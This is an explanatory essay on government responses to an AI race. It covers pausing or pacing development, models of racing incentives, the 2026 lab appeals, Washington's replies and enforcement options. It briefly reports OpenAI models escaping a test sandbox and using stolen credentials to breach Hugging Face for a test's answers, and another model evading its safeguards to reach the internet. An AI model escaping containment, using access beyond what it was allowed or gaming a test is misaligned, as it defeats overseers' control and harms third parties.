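# Government responses to an AI race: pausing, securing or nationalising development

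## The choice a worried government faces

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. In late 2026 the main competitors are American and Chinese. A government in such a race can fear both that advanced AI will do great harm and that a rival will have it sooner. Besides racing, it can stop development at home, guard the AI companies or take them over, threaten a rival's projects, or negotiate. Nearly every argument about these responses depends on whether one country can safely stop while others continue.

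### What the competitors are building

A frontier developer is a company or state project building the most capable AI models of its time. The leading American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. A developer's or country's lead is how far it is ahead of the next one, usually measured in the months the follower would need to reach the leader's current level.

The scarce input is compute, the processing power that comes mostly from specialised chips. Developers use it to train models, run them for customers and test research ideas, so a country short of chips falls behind on all three. That makes compute an obvious thing for a government to restrict, either by rationing it at home or by refusing to sell chips to a rival. But the scale of the infrastructure complicates any effort to monitor or enforce a slowdown, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could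 soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Large data centres are hard to hide, but inspecting one from the outside reveals little about what its chips are doing.

AI systems already write much of the software that goes into their successors. In June 2026 Anthropic said its model Claude wrote 80% of the company's code, Semafor reported. Recursive self-improvement is a further stage, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors, and those successors do the next round faster. People disagree about how far this would go. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* forecasts that development times will shrink from months to seconds. That seems too strong, because training a model takes time on a limited number of chips, however clever its designer. *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026),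 from the Internet Governance Project, a research group, disputes that self-improving software would end in an autonomous, all-powerful system. A government has reason to worry even if progress merely speeds up as it goes, because a few months' lead would then become a wider gap in ability, and there would be less time to test each model before the next one arrives.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, by Connor Martin, argues that people have lost control by definition once models are more capable than the people who train them. That is an overstatement, since people manage specialists who know more than they do, but an incident in the summer of 2026 gave the worry some support. Two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and reached the open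 internet through a previously unknown software flaw. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

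The same abilities are worth a great deal to a state. A model that can find an unknown flaw in order to cheat on a test can find one in an enemy's power grid. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the interviewer Jordan Schneider in 2025 that having many very intelligent systems able to control anything virtually would be a source of power in many ways. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay that criticises this line of thought, lists the military and political uses Amodei has in mind, including cyberattacks of unprecedented effectiveness, swarms of autonomous armed drones and total surveillance. He argues for helping the United States partly because he fears the Chinese Communist Party will gain these capabilities first. Martin cites a projection that AI capital spending could reach 2.5% of US GDP in 2027, so a government that slows frontier work risks economic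 growth as well as its military position.

### The options

A government can race, freeing or funding its developers to go as fast as they can and hoping that safety keeps up. It can also pause frontier development. In a unilateral pause, one country or company stops while others remain free to continue; a conditional pause lasts only while named rivals also stop. Pacing is milder than a pause, since frontier research continues but below its maximum speed. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing in terms a regulator could use, as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability.

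Other responses change who holds the technology and how securely. The government can secure its developers against sabotage and against theft of their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. It can also nationalise the developers by taking ownership of them or merging them into a state project. Soft nationalisation goes part of the way, using contracts, security rules, licences and shareholdings.

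The remaining options are aimed at the rival. A state can threaten to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would restrain one another through such threats. Alternatively, a state can seek an agreement on limits, which depends on verification (ways for each party to check that the others are complying).

Governments can combine these responses, and sometimes they almost have to. A pause does little good if a rival can steal the paused model and keep developing it, so a government that pauses also needs security. Other combinations conflict. If a state merges its developers into one guarded project purely for safety, other countries may think it is preparing to win the race.

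A government's options also depend on its country's place in the race. The leading state could use its lead of some months to take precautions, but it risks losing that lead if it delays too long. A close follower that stops alone falls further behind while the leader's most dangerous work continues, so it has more reason to press for an agreement, or to steal from the leader or threaten it. A state without frontier developers has no frontier work of its own to pause, but it can support a treaty and may have something the others need. The Netherlands, for example, has ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips.

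### The appeals of 2026

Calls to stop AI development predate 2026. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a pause in giant AI experiments, with Musk among the signatories. The institute recalled in its *Statement* (2026) that nobody heeded the letter. In 2026 the developers themselves began asking for a stop.

On 4 June Anthropic published a post by its co-founder Jack Clark and by Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm. They wanted a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or temporarily pause frontier work together (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic favoured a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions (quoted in Fortune, 2026), which is a demanding requirement.

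The Hugging Face breach followed in July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that it had forced the company to pause its model training and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July employees of the rival companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development at the frontier. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi, who supports the statement and reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and stressed that the request was to prepare for coordination later.

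Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. By one count that thezvi reproduced, the signatories made up nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff, about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff, and many were senior researchers. xAI was notably absent. The statement probably had to be worded modestly to attract so many signatories, but Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, criticised the text as soft-pedalling. Soares argued that if engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once.

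By September the request had become more urgent. Early that month the signatories of a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on frontier developers to negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties could verify. Then an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning about human extinction. Over the weekend of 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also argued that the Hugging Face agents had shown a degree of misalignment (behaviour at odds with what their developers intended) that would be catastrophic in a more capable swarm. He feared that such a swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months through a network of hijacked computers.

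Pacing, for Amodei, does not mean halting training. It means that companies take adequate time to make each model safe and that outsiders confirm it. He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever others did.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law may forbid rivals to make such a deal, so this step needs government help.
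- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He conceded that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Now, he thought, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. That depends on what China does in the meantime. After the essay, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a block on sales of the most advanced chips to China and a law on testing frontier models.

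Altman agreed and promised to admit outside evaluators as well. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to Martin, Google's leadership agreed within a day. But Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the concerns.

### Whose interest a slowdown would serve

Many people took Amodei's proposals as a sales pitch. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the argument more carefully. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but still finds "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", from a company that was ahead in the race and not worried enough to delay its own stock-market listing. He objects most sharply to Amodei's comparison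 of evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, because the law requires those supervisors to be there. Without a similar legal requirement, Karpf expects evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to check Enron, or to take jobs at the companies they examine.

Robert O'Callahan (2026), one of the July signatories, answered in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that everyone he knew on the list meant what they had signed. He is probably right, but sincere engineers can still be asking for rules that favour their employer. Slowing down also looked expensive, which is better evidence against the cynical reading. AI stocks fell in the week after the essay, and Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing. OpenAI, which by Karpf's own account was losing to Anthropic, had little to gain from rules that froze the order of the race. This evidence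 does not address the complaint about who writes the rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought President Trump foolish to say that AI needed no regulation, but also did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulation.

### Washington's answer

Trump replied on 13 September, telling reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins" and blaming the warnings on "negative forces" bringing up things that would not happen, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium because the country would "lose our edge to China", and said companies that wanted to slow down should simply do so, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium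 on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, also told the companies to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. He wanted to hold them accountable through product liability, without a government approval system (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 21 September that the companies "can slow down any time they want to", but that the government would not become their "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

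Bessent's point about liability is fair, since a company that puts the odds of catastrophe at one in ten should not expect the public to pay for the damage. The rest of the position is less consistent. If the American lead consists of what these companies have built, a voluntary slowdown would shorten it by as many months as a compulsory one. Telling each company that it is free to stop also does not address their complaint that none of them could slow down alone. Martin describes their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by pressing on whatever the others do, although all would be better off stopping together.

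The administration had also intervened in the industry. Nolan reports that over the summer it had Anthropic's two newest models suspended for several weeks under export controls and forced OpenAI to stagger the release of another. These measures limited who could use finished models, but Trump did not change his position on the pace of building them. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* that he promised on 29 September to "never stifle" a technology he expected to outdo the industrial revolution.

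That day Trump and the executives signed a voluntary accord. Speaker of the House Mike Johnson's *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026) describes it as a commitment to internal controls plus internal and external review. Independent audits were also planned, as was a ten-person board to oversee safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). These terms cover how companies check their models but let the companies decide how fast to develop them.

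The position had changed little by mid-November. In early October Bessent said the United States would propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents, but he repeated that "we cannot lose our lead to the Chinese", and Trump had just said he did not want a safety deal with Beijing (Stan, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, 2026). On 12 November Bessent was still faulting the companies, this time for the public backlash against AI (WORLD, *Bessent blames tech company messaging for AI backlash*, 2026). Congress may change sooner than the White House, since the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and Johnson's majority ends in January.

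## Why states race, and when stopping alone makes sense

American AI companies told Washington that none of them could slow down alone, and Speaker Johnson said much the same about the country as a whole. Both claims are about incentives, which researchers have studied using small mathematical models of such races since at least 2013. The models leave out most of politics, but they show which beliefs push a government towards racing and which would lead it to stop even if its rival did not.

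### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which combines its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

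Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff from winning. If it holds back, the leader wins and the second team can expect s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. The second team therefore holds back as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. Because any more safety would lead the second team to undercut it, the leader chooses Δ/e, or 1 once its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

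With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4 and so a 60% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.5 removes the danger. The model supports the common argument that a big lead improves safety, provided that the leader uses it to take precautions.

More competitors usually raise the risk of disaster, because the top two are then more likely to be close. When differences in skill matter about as much as differences in caution and enmity is at its maximum, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 67% chance of disaster for two fully informed teams and 83% for five. Halving the enmity lowers the two-team figure to 42%. More surprisingly, ignorance also lowers the risk. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the two-team risk at maximum enmity is 50%, because no team can see that a rival is close enough to justify taking less care.

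In this model every team chooses once and nobody can stop. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed whenever they like, from a full pause to a flat-out race. Safety research advances at a steady rate in the background. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of what that research can support, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A pause does not remove this risk at once, because existing AI models stay dangerous until safety research catches up.

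When the risk of disaster is low, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race, in the sense that neither gains by changing course alone. When the risk is high, the only equilibrium is for both to pace themselves, and at intermediate risk either outcome is stable. Pacing together is worth more than racing together only if the risk of disaster exceeds the extra profit growth from racing. If racing would raise each firm's profits by 30% a year and safety research could support half that speed, the risk would have to exceed about 15% a year. That is a high threshold, but the firms count only their own lost profits. A government that also counts its citizens' lives should be more willing to slow down.

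The two models seem to disagree about information because they treat timing differently. In the earlier model, teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that interact every day and can respond to cheating if they see it. They find that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm can build up a hidden lead before its rival responds. Their model is probably the better guide to a pause, since states can change course at any time.

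### Two kinds of dilemma

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI arms race between states as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. In its model, a state's security equals its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses while the other continues always loses security. Both sides end up with less safety than would be best for the world. But this result follows from the model's definition of security, which leaves out disaster. The paper justifies this omission on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate threat and loss of control a distant one, a claim that has been less plausible since the summer of 2026.

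In a trust dilemma, by contrast, each side prefers to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) illustrates this with invented payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that trusted its rival to hold back would therefore hold back too, because it would get 10 instead of 2.

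With these payoffs, a state needs little trust in its rival to justify holding back. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability x, it can expect 10x from holding back and 2x + (1 − x) from racing, so it should hold back whenever x is above one ninth. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, x would have to be above one half. If racing alone were worth 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and the state should race whatever the value of x. So people who disagree about which game the United States and China are playing mostly disagree about how good it would be to win alone.

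In both games, though, a state does better by racing if it is certain its rival will. A trust dilemma therefore supports a conditional pause, but it supports a unilateral one only if stopping first would persuade the rival to follow.

### Whether a race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions made by supporters of a race to superintelligence, and argue that the race must therefore be a trust dilemma. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. The second is that states understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first.

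One consequence is a risk of war, since a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a reason to attack before the project finished. Another is a greater risk of losing control. A system that can defeat every army is a mortal threat to its makers if they cannot control it. Its advantage would be decisive only if its abilities grew faster than other states could copy them, and such rapid growth would leave the least time to work out how to control it. Whoever commanded the system would also dominate their own country, so a race to protect liberal democracy could lead to a coup that ends it. A state would have to avoid all these dangers to win, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that each side would prefer that nobody tried.

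The point about control is the strongest because it relies on the same leap that makes winning attractive. A supporter of racing cannot easily accept that the leap would bring power and deny that it would bring danger. But many people who want to stay ahead of China do not expect a leap. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the dominant American view in 2024 was that the country should keep a general technological advantage. A government can pursue that advantage without believing in a single decisive invention, and their argument does not apply to a government that does so.

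Even if racing is dangerous, whether each side would rather hold back also depends on the probabilities. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which racing is rational. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it could build now. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it regards that outcome as equally bad, whether or not China keeps control. Building is then the smaller risk. An agreement that brought the 20% down below 10% would make holding back the smaller risk, which is in effect their case for negotiating.

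*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports a bleaker result, a "suicide region" of conditions in which competitors rush to deploy AI even though each expects a net loss from doing so. The region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse, because a disaster would strike everyone, including those who waited. If waiting does not make the disaster less likely, fear of it is no reason to wait, and competitors decide based only on the prize.

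Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to identify when each of these arguments holds. They assume a racing state has a 15% chance of catastrophe, based on surveys of experts, and allow the harm from catastrophe to exceed the value of winning. Each state stops regardless of what the other does if they consider that harm great enough, while both race if they consider it small, especially when they are nearly level. In between, the states may face a trust dilemma, or the leader may stop while the follower tries to overtake it. A shared pause is easier when winning brings a smaller advantage, or when there is moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

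Two of the paper's seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but they concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. Their lopsided case also needs careful reading, because pausing in this model means slowing down. A leader that is far enough ahead can therefore pause and still win, which in practice is closer to pacing development than halting it.

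### When stopping alone pays

The following example uses invented numbers to show what a government would have to believe before stopping alone. As in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, winning safely is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, and disaster is worth 0. If both states race, each wins half the time and the chance of disaster is p. If one stops, the other carries on alone and the chance of disaster is q.

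If there is no disaster, a state that races has equal odds of getting 1 or 1 − e, an average of 1 − e/2. Racing is therefore worth (1 − p)(1 − e/2). A state that stops gets 1 − e if its rival avoids disaster, so stopping is worth (1 − q)(1 − e). Stopping is the better choice when (1 − q)(1 − e) is greater than (1 − p)(1 − e/2).

If e and p are both 0.5, racing is worth 0.375. Stopping is worth 0.40 if the rival working alone has a 20% chance of disaster, but only 0.30 if that chance is 40%. The two options are equal at 25%, so stopping is better only if the rival working alone cuts the danger by more than half. The table gives this break-even value of q for other beliefs.

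| Chance of disaster if both race (p) | Mild enmity (e = 0.2) | Moderate enmity (e = 0.5) | Strong enmity (e = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | never pays | never pays |
| 50% | 44% | 25% | never pays |
| 80% | 78% | 70% | 40% |

A government that thinks a race has a one-in-five chance of ending in disaster should not stop alone unless it hardly minds losing. One that thinks disaster is probable may have good reason to stop alone, even against a fairly hostile rival. This helps explain why people who agree about the facts of the competition disagree sharply about a pause. If the rival is no more careful alone than in a race, so that q equals p, the chance of avoiding disaster is the same whether the government races or stops, and it cancels out of the comparison. Racing is then the better choice at any enmity above zero, however likely disaster is, which is the suicide region again.

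In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a rival becomes more careful once nobody challenges it, since a lone team gains nothing by cutting corners. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that a firm can pause by itself and benefit from its rival's own wish to avoid disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies states that can use a dangerous technology before learning to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state does not use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. This is only partly reassuring, because a leader that stops for long enough lets the lagging state catch up.

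There are also ordinary reasons to doubt that the rival would relax. A paused country can start again at any time, and a rival that expects this may speed up during the pause. Companies inside the rival country may still be racing one another. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary will not take more precautions just because it has more time.

The example leaves out time, and including it strengthens the case for stopping. A follower needs months to reach the level at which disaster becomes possible, and a leader that has paused can watch the follower's progress and resume. A short pause by the leading country is therefore less risky than the table implies, but a permanent one is just as risky. Few governments will believe the numbers that would justify a permanent pause.

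### Whether China is in the same race

All these calculations assume that the rival would keep pursuing the same goal. American politicians usually take this for granted about China, but Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* disputes it. China's AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of its national AI strategy, mentions neither superintelligence nor artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). The initiative aims to spread the use of AI across industry, to help the economy and cope with demographic change. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Beijing has not gathered the country's compute into a central project, and its top economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity.

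Chinese companies' stated goals are more ambitious than those in these documents. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all talked of building AGI. Transformer argues that these companies invest far less than American developers, and compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. But Zhipu is a poor measure of how much Chinese companies invest. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

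The lack of a central project is also weak evidence that a country isn't racing, since the United States has no such project and its companies are still widely seen as racing. American officials have not always had superintelligence in mind either. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction, and David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology.

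Scarcity explains part of the Chinese approach. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese developers to bet everything on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Wide use of AI suits the country's strengths in industry, data and mid-level engineering talent. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and expect AGI to need a body that can act in the physical world. Restraint caused by a shortage of chips could end once developers can get more of them, though the scientific doubts might remain.

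Some of those who warned Washington about a race stood to benefit from the warning. In 2017, according to Transformer, Sam Altman told American spy agencies that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could match it. One official who heard him came to see the warning as a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a Californian bill on safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. Such motives do not determine whether the claim is true. Transformer also has interests of its own, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supported think tanks that appear to have influenced the Biden administration's limits on chip sales to China.

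On this evidence, the Chinese state is not making a national bid for superintelligence, though several Chinese companies are trying to build it with less compute than their American rivals. A short American pause would therefore be less dangerous than Johnson's warning suggests, because no crash programme is ready to exploit it. This evidence is a poor guide to what Beijing would do if the Americans stopped for years and superintelligence looked close. American behaviour could also affect that decision. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that Washington's new AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. If that complaint is typical, talk of a race makes the rival less careful, and so raises q as well as p.

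### Anthropic's promises about stopping alone

Anthropic has faced a version of this choice. In September 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules that required stricter safeguards for more capable models. If the safeguards were not ready, the company had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. This promise applied regardless of what competitors did. Even then, Anthropic suspected that it could not meet the strictest requirements alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time those requirements mattered.

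In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the promise. Anthropic (2026) explained that governments had moved slowly and that politics had turned against regulation. Its tests could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for others to act. One company also could not achieve some safeguards alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive asking what sense it made to keep unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

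Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one careful developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could be less safe. In the terms of the example, Anthropic thinks q would be higher than p. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) put hypothetical figures on this. If things have an 80% chance of going right when Anthropic moves fast, and 60% when anyone else does, stopping alone is a bad bet even for a company with no enmity. The reasoning is valid, but every competitor can think itself the careful one, in which case none of them would stop.

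Anthropic's remaining promise depends on its rivals. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. This is close to the leader's best strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the firm in front stops and waits for either safety research or its rival to catch up. But the commitment does not apply in a close race, which is where Armstrong and colleagues find the most danger. In April the company added that it might consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it did not commit to doing so.

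In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. The company did build the safeguards for the earlier levels, where it could afford them, but its promise failed when keeping it threatened to become expensive. Some concluded that no developer's safety promises were worth anything, which goes too far given the safeguards Anthropic did build.

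In June, Anthropic called for a way for AI companies to pause together and repeated that if only one stopped, its rivals would race ahead (*Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development*, The Straits Times, 2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had said that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules (Chan and O'Brien, *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, 2026).

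Then, on 30 November, Anthropic slowed down a little on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got round its safeguards and reached the internet, whereas Anthropic had no such incident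 to respond to.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, but the delay may do almost nothing for the world's safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, though he thought the true figure slightly higher. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it throughout, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because a company that stops alone makes a real sacrifice for a tiny benefit that everyone shares.

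Anthropic's nearest competitors are other American developers, and it has no power over them. The US government has an advantage here because it could slow them all at once. It would then have to worry only about foreign rivals, which Amodei thinks are further behind. Anthropic's retreat from its promise is therefore good evidence of how much restraint one company can sustain alone, but weaker evidence of how much a country can.

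## What a pause would stop, and how it could be ordered

The US government could slow all its developers at once, but it would first have to decide what they must stop doing. A developer trains large models, runs research experiments, lets AI systems do some of that research, releases finished models and builds data centres. An order to stop any one of these activities would allow the others to continue. The government would also need the legal power to give the order, and the powers it used in the summer of 2026 did not cover training.

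### Five things an order could stop

Large training runs are the most familiar target, and the open letter of 2023 asked for a six-month halt to them. An inspector would measure a run in arithmetic operations, by multiplying the number of chips by their useful speed and running time. For example, 100,000 chips each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would do 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A developer would struggle to hide a run of that size from anyone who could see its power use and computing records.

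But a cap on operations doesn't cover every way of improving a model. A developer could stop just below the cap and then improve the model by fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett for pauses triggered by dangerous test results, would therefore also stop fine-tuning and work on any similar model. It leaves open how to measure similarity. A fixed cap also becomes less effective as methods improve. If researchers halve the compute needed for a given ability, a model trained at the cap will match one that used to need twice as much.

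Those methods come from research, which a halt to training runs does not stop and may even speed up. Alaga and Schuett repeat the advice that developers should plan other projects for the chips left idle by a pause. That is sensible for the company, but it could give its researchers more compute. Lifland expected so little from Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining because research would continue in the meantime.

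The government could instead limit the compute that developers spend on research. Counting a company's chips is fairly easy, but an inspector would also need to know whether each chip was being used for capabilities research, safety research or serving customers. One experiment can be both capabilities and safety research, and a developer could relabel its work or rent chips through another company. A blunter rule would cap the share of chips used for anything except serving customers. Nobody would then have to judge a researcher's purpose, but safety researchers would lose compute during a pause meant to help them catch up.

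Amodei proposes a narrower speed limit, on using new models to build newer ones. In a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he suggests a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. He does not want to ban such use entirely, since developers have used AI for years for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data.

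To enforce this, an inspector would need access to the company's internal records to see when the model became ready and what everyone had used it for since then. Research by people and older models would continue. Anthropic's 14-day version lets staff use the new model for safety and security work, so a developer could pass off capabilities research as safety research. It could also improve its models in many small steps, none of which counted as significant.

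*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the rule in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is limited because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly behind. The delay also grows more slowly than the wait, as making the wait more than four times as long produced only 3.4 times the delay. On these figures, an agency would have to impose a wait of about six months, and probably longer, to delay ASI by a year, the least that Amodei hoped for.

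Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, calculated that 14-day waits would gain at most 84 days, assuming six more generations of models before people lose control and no progress during each wait. Amodei recommends waits of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to commercial pressure. Amodei says the company may lengthen its wait over time.

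Stopping release to the public is easier to check, because customers can see whether a new model is on sale. Anthropic has recently and voluntarily paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. A release pause makes sense if the main worry is criminals using the model, but it does much less to prevent loss of control, because training and internal use continue. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test. A developer could also evade the limit by selling a model privately to chosen partners, or by upgrading an old model without changing its name.

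The last target is data centre construction, which an inspector could check from satellite photographs, building permits and applications for grid connections. Existing data centres would keep working, so a halt would have little effect at first. Developers could install faster chips in old buildings or build in another country. Construction is therefore a poor target for a short pause, though halting it would matter more if the pause lasted for years.

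Amodei worries most about automated research, but the limits that outsiders can check most easily do the least to slow it. A government that wanted to slow this research would need inspectors inside the companies.

### What OpenAI's pauses can show

A developer can stop quickly if it wants to, as OpenAI has done twice. On 18 August, after the Hugging Face breach, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. In a broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

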